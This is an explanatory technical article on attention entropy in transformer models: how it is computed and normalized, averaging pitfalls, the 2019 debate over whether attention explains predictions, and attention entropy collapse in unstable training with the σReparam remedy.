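# Attention entropy as a signal of model behavior and a means of controlling it

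## What attention entropy measures

Attention entropy measures how widely a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, spreads its attention over the text available to it. It is low when the network draws almost all its information from one or two words, and high when it draws a little from each of many. The name comes from information theory, where Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to measure how spread out a set of probabilities is.

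Attention entropy is appealing partly because it is easy to compute. A transformer already computes its attention, so anyone with access to a model's internals can calculate the entropy without labelled data or further training. Researchers have linked it to training runs that break down, memorized text and images, failures on long documents, hallucination and reasoning. Many of these links are correlations. In other experiments, researchers change the entropy deliberately and measure the effect on the model's behavior, and these results may not agree with the correlations.

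### One step of attention

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. One part of each layer processes every token separately. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens through several attention heads that run in parallel. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models with 16 layers of 16 heads each, or 256 heads in all.

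Each head uses learned matrices to turn a token's vector into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then updates the token in three steps.

1. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token that the current one can read, which in most language models means itself and everything before it. Dividing each product by the square root of the vectors' length in numbers, d, gives the attention scores: sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d.
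2. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are never negative and add up to one: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).
3. The head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight: o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

Suppose a token can read four tokens and the scores are 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 7, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 10, so the attention weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The head's output is 0.7 times the first token's value vector plus 0.1 times each of the others. The layer then applies a learned projection to each head's output and adds the results. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) writes this out in full. Each head has its own attention weights, and so its own entropy.

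### From weights to a single number

The attention entropy of one token in one head is

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ,

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the example, the large weight contributes 0.25 and the three small ones 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94 nats. If the head had put all its weight on one token the entropy would be 0. If it had given each token 0.25 the entropy would be ln 4, or 1.39, which is the most that four tokens allow. Raising e to the entropy gives a more intuitive figure: e^0.94 is about 2.6, so this head's attention is as spread out as an even split over 2.6 tokens.

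The maximum entropy depends on how many tokens are visible, so raw values are hard to compare. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, which studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The attention heads could attend to 4 items in one dataset and 35 in the other, so the largest possible entropy differed by a factor of about 2.6. The usual remedy is to divide by the maximum, which gives the normalized attention entropy, H / ln n, where n is the number of visible tokens. It lies between 0 and 1. The normalized entropy in the example is 0.94 / 1.39, or 0.68.

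### Attention temperature

The simplest way to change a working model's attention entropy is to divide all the scores by a number, the attention temperature τ, before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model unchanged. The results for the four-token example are as follows.

| Temperature | Weights | Entropy (nats) | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
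| 1 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 1.27 | 0.92 |

Raising the temperature τ never lowers attention entropy. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that entropy changes with temperature at the rate Var(s) / τ³, where Var(s) is the variance of the scores, weighted by the current attention weights. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only when all the scores are equal, in which case the weights are uniform at any temperature. At very high temperatures, every head averages the value vectors of every token it can attend to.

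Changing the temperature makes a head's attention more or less selective but doesn't reorder the tokens, so the token with the highest score always keeps the largest weight. If that is the wrong token, lowering the temperature gives it even more weight.

### Longer texts

Raw entropy tends to rise as a text gets longer, even if nothing about the head changes, because softmax weights must add up to one and every extra token takes a share. If all scores lie between −B and B, no token in a text of n tokens can receive a weight above e^(2B) / n, so the entropy is at least ln n − 2B. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *LM-Infinite*, showing that attention entropy grows without limit as the text gets longer if the scores are bounded. They also measured entropy in Llama-2, an open language model from Meta, and found that it kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of the length,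 past the 4,000 or so tokens of the model's training texts.

Dividing entropy by ln n removes only part of its growth with context length. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses attention entropy to study training for reasoning, normalizes this way because it "removes the mechanical growth of raw entropy with visible context length." But the bound above keeps H between ln n − 2B and ln n, so H / ln n still approaches 1 as n grows, a limit that *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives formally. In the four-token example, if the number of competing tokens that score 0 rises from three to 999 while the favored token's score stays at 1.95, the favored token's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.007 and the normalized entropy rises from 0.68 to 0.999.

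Real models show the same drift, but less of it, because their scores are not so flat. In a model with ordinary full attention, trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Hu and colleagues found a mean entropy of 4.44 nats at that length and 7.07 nats at about 64,000 tokens. Dividing by the logarithm of the length gives roughly 0.49 and 0.64. The longer inputs only add earlier text, so the final 8,000 tokens, including the 16 whose attention they measured, are identical at every length. The added text alone therefore raised the normalized value by 0.15. When a paper reports that some group of answers has higher attention entropy, normalized or not, it is worth checking first whether those answers were longer or came later in the text.

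### Averaging

A model has a separate attention entropy for every token, head and layer. Any single figure for the attention entropy of a model or an answer is an average of thousands of these values, and the order of operations affects the result more than one might expect.

Averaging the entropies of attention heads can give a different result from averaging their weights first and then computing the entropy. If one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all its weight on token B, each has an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0, which indicates perfectly focused attention. Averaging the weights first gives A and B 0.5 each, an even split with an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

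Because entropy is concave, averaging attention weights before computing entropy gives a value at least as high as computing each entropy first and then averaging. Gupta and colleagues therefore warn against averaging weights across examples. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026) proves that when heads attend to entirely separate sets of tokens, averaging their weights first raises the result by exactly the logarithm of the number of heads, or 2.77 nats for 16 heads.

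The excess measures how much the heads disagree, which is sometimes the quantity of interest. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports both figures for an image model with extra training objectives meant to make its heads specialize. Entropy per head was lower than in the original model, while the entropy of the averaged weights was high. Both figures are needed to show that each head concentrated on a small region and that together the heads covered much of the picture.

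Readers can mistake the entropy of a layer's averaged attention for the entropy of its individual heads. Li and colleagues average the weights of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy, and describe tokens with high values as drawing on diffuse context. That is a fair description of the layer as a whole, but the individual heads may not be diffuse, since sharp heads that attend to different tokens would produce an equally high value.

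Papers also differ in which tokens they include. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, average over all positions, heads and examples. *Integral Transformer* (2025) uses only the last token of a passage because it can attend to the most text. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) keeps the heads separate and averages over the tokens of the question, the reasoning or the answer. It also replaces Shannon entropy with the Rényi entropy of order 2, −ln Σ aⱼ², which gives more influence to the largest weights. For the four-token example, the Rényi entropy is 0.65 nats, compared with a Shannon entropy of 0.94. So if one paper reports an entropy of 2 nats and another reports 3, the difference may come only from how they calculated it.

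### Attention entropy and predictive entropy

Attention entropy is different from predictive entropy, which is better known. After the last layer, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and predictive entropy is the entropy of those probabilities. It is high when many continuations are plausible. Attention entropy is calculated over the tokens already in the text, and each position has one value per head rather than a single value for the whole model.

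Attention entropy and predictive entropy can, in principle, vary independently. After "She opened the", a head may put nearly all its attention on "opened" even though dozens of nouns could follow, so attention entropy is low while predictive entropy is high. The reverse also occurs when the last word of a summary is almost certain but depends on evidence from all over the document. In practice, Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two. Still, whenever attention entropy seems to detect errors, predictive entropy is the obvious alternative to compare it with, because it is even easier to compute and a model's uncertainty about its next word is natural to check before examining the model's internals.

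### What the number leaves out

Shuffling the four weights in the example among the tokens leaves the entropy at 0.94. Entropy therefore doesn't show whether the favored token was the relevant fact, a comma, or an attention sink, which is a token (often the first) that receives much attention regardless of its meaning. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, which compares models on grid puzzles, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) write that lower entropy means more concentrated attention, "not better reasoning." They had to run a separate experiment, blocking attention from one region of the prompt at a time, to learn which part mattered. One model had fairly diffuse attention but still depended clearly on the worked examples in its prompt.

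The formula also leaves out the value vectors, which carry the information. If two tokens have identical value vectors, the head's output is the same however it divides its attention between them, but the entropy can be anything from 0 to 0.69. If the two vectors are opposites, equal weights cancel them out. Cunningham and Cirone account for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector relative to the output, and by the cosine of the angle between the two. The product is negative when the value vector points against the output.

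The measure was tested on four language models by removing the tokens it ranked highest and recording how much worse the models became at predicting text. It identified the important tokens better than any of three alternatives. Raw attention weights came last, and attention entropy is computed from these weights alone.

A head with low entropy, and so sharply focused attention, may still have little effect on a model's predictions. In the first layer of the table-reading model, Gupta and colleagues found two heads with the same normalized entropy, 0.22. Removing one of them affected predictions in one of the two tasks more than removing any other single head in the model, while removing the other had almost no effect. This evidence comes from a single small model on synthetic data.

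### Signal and control

Although attention entropy is a crude statistic, it can still predict model behavior well, and changing it can still have large effects. These are separate claims, so the following sections consider them separately for each case.

Attention entropy can be used as a signal to predict or detect a behavior without changing the model. Tests of such a signal should check whether it still predicts the behavior after controlling for simpler explanations, especially text length, position in the text and predictive entropy. Studies of detectors often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a hallucination detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value of 0.3 means that the detector has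 its sign backwards, and flipping it gives 0.7. The direction matters because there is no general rule about which end of the entropy scale is bad. Zhai and colleagues associate very low entropy with unstable training, while Han and colleagues associate high entropy with failure on long texts.

A detector with a good AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the behavior is. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers. If one answer in a hundred is a hallucination, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

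Researchers can use attention entropy as a control by deliberately raising or lowering it and checking whether the model's behavior shifts in the expected direction. Zare Zade and colleagues did this by raising the attention temperature to make a model worse at recalling particular facts. The model's probability for the factual words in its answers fell much faster than its probability for grammatical words such as "is" and "the". An experiment like this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but a new temperature changes every weight in every head at once, and almost any disturbance of that size might damage recall. A cleaner test adds a comparison that disturbs the weights about as much without changing the entropy, for instance by shuffling the weights among the tokens.

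## Can attention change while the output stays the same?

Attention entropy leaves out the value vectors, so it can change while a head's output stays the same, and vice versa. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much this matters in trained models, usually by asking whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

### The algebra

If two tokens have the same value vector, (2, 1), an attention head that attends only to them outputs (2, 1) whether its weights are (0.5, 0.5) or (1, 0). The entropy of the weights is 0.69 nats in the first case and 0 in the second.

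When the value vectors differ, the output can change while the entropy stays the same. With v₁ = (2, 0) and v₂ = (0, 2), attention weights of (0.8, 0.2) give an output of (1.6, 0.4). Swapping the weights to (0.2, 0.8) changes the output to (0.4, 1.6), but the entropy remains 0.50 nats.

If the weights change from aⱼ to aⱼ′, the output changes by Σⱼ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)vⱼ. These weight changes add up to zero, so the sum equals Σⱼ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)(vⱼ − v̄), where v̄ is the mean value vector. If all the value vectors are close to their mean, even a complete redistribution of attention barely changes the output.

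The output can also stay the same when all the value vectors are different. If three tokens have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their values, putting all the weight on the middle token gives an output of 1, and so does splitting it evenly between the outer two. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have numbers, infinitely many sets of weights can give the same output. With 1,000 tokens and value vectors of 64 numbers, for example, fixing the output imposes 64 equations on the weights, and requiring them to add up to one imposes another. By a rough count, that leaves at least 935 independent directions in which the weights can change.

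One proposed fix is to remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that what remains is no longer a set of probabilities, so it has no Shannon entropy, and offers a different projection that does give probabilities.

None of this proves that a trained model would ever produce the alternative attention weights. A model has to compute its attention weights from the text, and it may be unable to produce most of the alternatives.

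### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace worked mainly with bidirectional LSTMs. These older networks read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

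Jain and Wallace first compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word (its gradient), and how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Attention and gradients agreed only modestly on film reviews, at 0.37, and even less on posts about hockey and baseball, at about 0.1. A simpler network that processes each word separately scored about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the low agreement, because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on the state for "waste" isn't necessarily a weight on the word "waste".

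They then shuffled the trained attention weights among the words, 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often tiny, even when one word had held most of the attention. In one negative film review it was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these shuffles changed the attention entropy.

Finally, they searched for adversarial attention weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but keep the prediction within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for questions about a passage). They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the adversarial weights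 on "was", but the prediction was practically the same.

Diabetes was an exception. When a summary indicated the disease, changing the attention changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words are enough to identify it.

### Removing the words with the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested what happens when a classifier loses the items it attends to most. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final layer. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of reviews. Some classifiers attended to individual words, while others attended first to words and then to sentences.

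Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision, even though the recurrent classifiers tested typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. Part of the reason is that several sentences can contain the same information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

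They also removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranked the items well, removing them from the highest weight down should change the decision quickly. This order beat a random one in many cases, but ranking by gradient was usually better. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without this mixing, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

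Softmax attention over hundreds of words often gives large weights to only a few, but Serrano and Smith often had to remove many of the low-weight words as well before the decision changed. So even when the entropy is as low as an even split over three words would give, the decision may depend on many more.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them. The attention layer and the rest of the network adapt to each other during training, so substituting arbitrary weights breaks the link between them that made attention look informative.

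The search also had far too much freedom. It chose new weights separately for each text, and a two-way classifier outputs only one number. The average film review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep that number steady, and its success is unsurprising. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

A fairer adversary is a complete model that attends differently across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models to minimize

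TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where a is the adversary and b the original. The first term penalizes different predictions, the second rewards different attention, and λ sets the balance. On film reviews the adversary reached an average divergence of 0.62, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, it matched the original's score of 0.775 at a divergence of 0.41, but fell to 0.690 when pushed to 0.65. So developers can train a model whose attention looks different from what the model actually uses. But on most of the datasets it was harder than the text-by-text search had suggested.

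They also measured how much attention varies without an adversary by training eight models that differed only in their random starting point. Attention was quite stable on single sentences from film reviews, but on summaries of patients without diabetes it varied so much that the divergent weights Jain and Wallace found there look less remarkable.

Another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests gives some evidence that the original weights are a better guide to the text than the adversary's. They took the attention weights from each trained model and imposed them on a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If both sets of weights were equally good guides, the simple network should perform equally well with either.

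| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Film review sentences | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Trained adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights did better than the adversary's on every task except anemia, and better than weights the simple network had learned itself, so they clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be informative about a film review even if the original LSTM didn't rely on it, so the test doesn't show what that model used.

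Wiegreffe and Pinter's broader objection is that attention can provide "an explanation; not the explanation." If a review contains both "dull" and "badly acted", either phrase is a sensible reason for a negative rating, and one reason doesn't make the other false. This defends attention as a plausible explanation, meaning one that a person would find reasonable. They agreed that the existence of adversaries should make researchers cautious about treating attention as a faithful explanation, which has to identify what the model's computation depended on. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts their argument for a model that predicts which laws apply to a case, but also removes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the predictions change.

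The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The disagreement also matters less for using attention entropy as a signal than for using it as a control, since entropy can predict errors without explaining them. Using it as a control requires evidence of faithfulness, because changing attention works only if the model depends on it.

### Tasks that depend on attention

Some of the 2019 classifiers performed almost as well without learned attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM with equal weights on every word, its F1 score fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They argue that attention doesn't explain a model's output when the task doesn't require attention.

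*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared these classifiers with recurrent models for harder tasks. The researchers either made all the attention weights in trained models equal or shuffled them. The scores changed by the following number of points:

| Task | Original score | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
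| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Equal weights reduced performance modestly on reviews and severely on the other tasks. On SNLI, which has three possible answers, the model with equal weights was right about 33% of the time, no better than guessing. Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to what determines the learned weights. In their review classifiers, a word's attention score depends only on its own hidden state, so attention acts as a fixed filter. In the other tasks, the score also depends on a question, a second sentence or the translation so far, and the model needs attention to find the text relevant at that moment.

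The table also separates the effect of entropy from the effect of moving attention to the wrong words. In every row, shuffling the weights did about as much damage as making them equal, even though shuffling doesn't change the entropy. This suggests that most of the large loss on SNLI came from no longer giving the right words the most weight. An experiment that only flattened the attention might have led one to blame that loss on high entropy.

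The similarity of the value vectors also helps explain why shuffling attention weights affects review classifiers so little. When the vectors are similar, shuffling their weights barely changes the weighted average. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the average cosine between each hidden state in an LSTM and the mean of all the hidden states in the text. A value of 1 would mean they all point the same way. Across 12 datasets, this average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. For film reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions.

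They then trained an LSTM with an extra penalty on similar hidden states, which lowered the similarity score for film reviews to 0.08 and reduced accuracy by about one point. In models trained this way, shuffling the attention weights did change the predictions, and the weights agreed better with gradients. This is good evidence that the similarity between hidden states helped cause the earlier results, though the penalty may have changed the models in other ways too.

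### Weighting attention by the value vectors

A head's contribution to its layer is Σⱼ aⱼ f(xⱼ), where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is that token's value vector after the layer's output projection. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) improves on raw attention weights by measuring a token's contribution as the length of aⱼ f(xⱼ), so a large weight on a very short vector counts for little.

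They applied this to BERT, a transformer that reads a whole passage at once and predicts missing words. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives a lot of attention to punctuation and to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a paragraph. Both had short vectors, so they contributed much less than their weights suggested. The more attention the separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no lower on average.

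The same correction helped in translation, where attention should link each word to its counterpart in the other language. In a German–English transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues identified the linked words first by weight alone and then by the length of the weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two programs built to link words across languages had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

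The correction can change the entropy considerably. Take the earlier example of a head with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, whose normalized entropy is 0.68. Suppose the token with the 0.7 weight is a separator whose vector is a tenth as long as the others. The contributions are then 0.07, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, or shares of 0.19, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.27, with a normalized entropy of 0.99. The attention weights are fairly concentrated on one token, but all four tokens contribute almost equally to the head's output.

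Measuring contributions by vector length still leaves some problems. If two tokens have identical value vectors, weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) produce the same output but different contributions. Length also ignores direction, so two large contributions may cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone's measure, which multiplies by a cosine, addresses the cancellation but not the problem with identical vectors.

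### Evidence from language models

The 2019 numbers come from small recurrent models, nearly all with one layer of attention close to the output, and don't transfer directly to language models. Serrano and Smith excluded the multi-head attention that transformers use. The algebra applies to each head of a language model, but there are hundreds of heads, and later layers can make up for a change in an earlier one. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how researchers turned from inspecting attention to removing heads and measuring the effect. They warn that removal can also mislead, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect and both look unimportant.

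More recent work has tested language models themselves. For example, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) redirected attention and checked whether behavior changed too.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to predict which parts of a prompt a language model relies on. Their method, AT2, starts from the observation that some attention heads are much more informative than others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head attended to the three distances that appeared in the model's answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

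AT2 gives each head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a piece of text s as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s),

where Aₕ(s) is the head's total attention to s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients come from ablations, in which the researchers hide parts of the text and see what happens. For each of 2,000 training examples, they hid random parts of the text 32 times, each time measuring how likely the model still was to give its original answer. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these effects. This takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but only once.

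Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples from Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its scores predicted the effect of removing text better than gradients or a plain average over all attention heads, which did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 was about as accurate as running many ablations on each new example, but took less than half the time of a single pass through the model. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

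AT2 is the best evidence here that attention weights in language models contain information about what the models use, but it took causal experiments to identify which heads to trust. Averaging the entropy of all heads may have the same weakness as averaging their attention, since uninformative heads count as much as useful ones. AT2 also depends on which text receives the attention, and entropy discards that information.

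Attention can also stay the same while behavior changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models instructed not to use a particular word. On prompts that strongly favored the word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention share of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when the model avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Average attention therefore didn't distinguish obedience from failure, though averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few important ones.

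### A large effect with almost no attention

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) reports a mismatch in a small transformer trained on number theory rather than language. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank is the number of independent solutions that generate its infinite families of solutions in fractions. The model predicts whether the rank is 0 or 1 from 128 numbers, a₁ to a₁₂₈, which encode how many solutions the equation has in various finite number systems. It is right about 99% of the time.

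Konda used activation patching to find out which inputs matter. This method runs the model on a rank-0 curve and a rank-1 curve, copies the internal vector at one position from the rank-0 run into the rank-1 run, and measures how far the output moves toward rank 0. A full switch scores 1. The table gives the average score over 200 pairs of curves, alongside the attention weight in one head of the first layer.

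| Input | Effect of patching | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| a₁₁ | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

This head gave almost no attention to a₃₁, the input with the largest effect, and gave the most of the four to a₁₁, which had little effect. Attention reflected the general pattern more reliably. Konda trained 50 such models, and in 198 of their 200 first-layer heads, attention favored prime-numbered positions, which makes mathematical sense because the values there determine all the others.

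The attention weights in the table come from one head of one model, so another head may have attended to a₃₁. A value vector with a large norm could also give a small weight a large effect. In either case, the entropy of this head's attention would not show how much the model relied on a₃₁.

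## Entropy collapse and unstable training

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Sometimes the loss instead swings up and down, or diverges, meaning it rises and doesn't recover. Zhai and colleagues found that these failures tend to coincide with sharp falls in attention entropy. They used the term "entropy collapse" for a fall to near zero.

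Researchers tracked attention entropy while training Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. Even in a carefully tuned run, the loss fluctuated early in training when the entropy dipped. When they doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, entropy fell to near zero and training diverged. Models for translation and speech recognition showed the same pattern.

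### Lowering the temperature during training

To test whether low entropy causes instability, Zhai and colleagues trained an image classifier for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). They cut the attention temperature from 1 to 0.1 in every layer partway through training, at the start of a chosen epoch.

A cut at epoch 10 came during warmup, when the learning rate gradually rises to its full value. Entropy in the first layer then dropped to near zero, and training became unstable. After a cut at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but it ended up less accurate than a model trained without a cut. Models also recovered from cuts at epochs 30 and 80.

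The size of the cut mattered too. Lowering the temperature below 0.15 at epoch 10 destabilized training, but the model recovered from temperatures between 0.16 and 1. Raising it to 100 temporarily hurt performance but didn't destabilize training, so a sudden change in temperature isn't enough by itself to cause instability.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the instability to the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss near its minimum is λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηλ)x. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, x goes from 1 to −0.5, which is closer to the minimum. With λ = 25, it goes from 1 to −1.5, and each further step overshoots by more. Plain gradient descent diverges when λ exceeds 2/η. For AdamW, the optimizer in this experiment, the limit is roughly 38/η.

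The curvature of a real model's loss varies by direction, and the model's sharpness is the largest of these curvatures (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). The cut at epoch 10 pushed the sharpness over the limit, but the cut at epoch 50 did not. This explains the different outcomes, but not why the later cut raised the sharpness less.

### Why growing weights permit collapse

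Entropy can only get close to zero if some attention scores are much larger than others, which requires large query and key weights or large token vectors. Zhai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For n tokens,

H ≥ ln(1 + (n−1)β) + σ√(n(n−1)) β / (1 + (n−1)β), with β = exp(−σ√(n/(n−1))).

Here σ is the product of the spectral norms of the combined query-key matrix W_K W_Qᵀ and of XXᵀ, where X holds the token vectors. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This version omits the division by √d. For 100 tokens, the bound works out as follows.

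| σ | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.000004 |

The most concentrated attention that a given σ allows has one token with a high score and all the others sharing a single lower score. The proof's bound is the entropy of that arrangement. For large σ, the bound shrinks roughly as nσe^(−σ), so modest growth in the weights removes almost all protection against collapse. But a large σ only makes collapse possible, because bigger weights that raise every score by the same amount don't change the attention weights.

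Adam-type optimizers contribute to this growth because they rescale the update to each number in a weight matrix to roughly the same size. Zhai and colleagues prove that, unless the gradients are mostly noise, the spectral norm of an idealized Adam update grows at least as fast as the square root of the matrix's width. Large batches can make the problem worse because they require higher learning rates. *MERIT* (2025) reports that in GPT models trained with large batches, the largest attention score rises steeply and attention weights are close to 0 or 1.

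### σReparam

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) W,

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a learned number. It works like this:

1. Estimate σ(W) by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction that W stretches most. One round per training step is enough, because W changes slowly.
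2. Divide W by the estimate, so that its spectral norm becomes 1.
3. Multiply by γ, which starts at 1. The spectral norm of Ŵ is now γ.
4. Train W and γ together. When training ends, compute Ŵ once and keep it, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

The model can still learn large weights, but their overall size now depends on one number, and updates to that number don't grow with the layer's width.

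In the main test, the researchers varied a well-tuned recipe for an image classifier, combining two learning rates, two batch sizes, and training with and without warmup. Seven of the eight combinations diverged. With σReparam, none did, and the average accuracy was 81.4%. This is strong evidence that σReparam makes training more robust, but weaker evidence about the role of entropy, because the researchers applied σReparam to every linear layer, including those outside attention, and also removed the layer normalization that precedes each block in the original model.

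The learned γ is essential for accuracy. Fixing every spectral norm at 1 also gave stable training, but accuracy was only 69.8%, compared with 81.9% for σReparam in a similar setup. In translation models with 100 encoder layers and 100 decoder layers, a design called DeepNorm diverged in two of three runs. Adding σReparam prevented all the failures, but the average translation score was 28.0, compared with 29.2 for the one DeepNorm run that did not diverge.

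### Cause or symptom?

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether entropy collapse causes instability. Their temperature experiment can't settle the question, because dividing the scores by 0.1 multiplies both the scores and the gradient that passes back through this division to the queries and keys by ten. Either change could destabilize training, whatever happens to the entropy.

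Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, which studies language models of up to 350 million parameters. They trained the models in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, using a version of attention whose rounding errors eventually make training collapse. At each step they computed the gradients both with and without these rounding errors, then used the clean gradients for only one part of the model. All six uncorrected runs collapsed, but none of the eight runs with clean query and key gradients did, even though the errors still affected the gradients everywhere else. When only the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) received clean gradients, seven of eight runs collapsed and the eighth stalled at a high loss.

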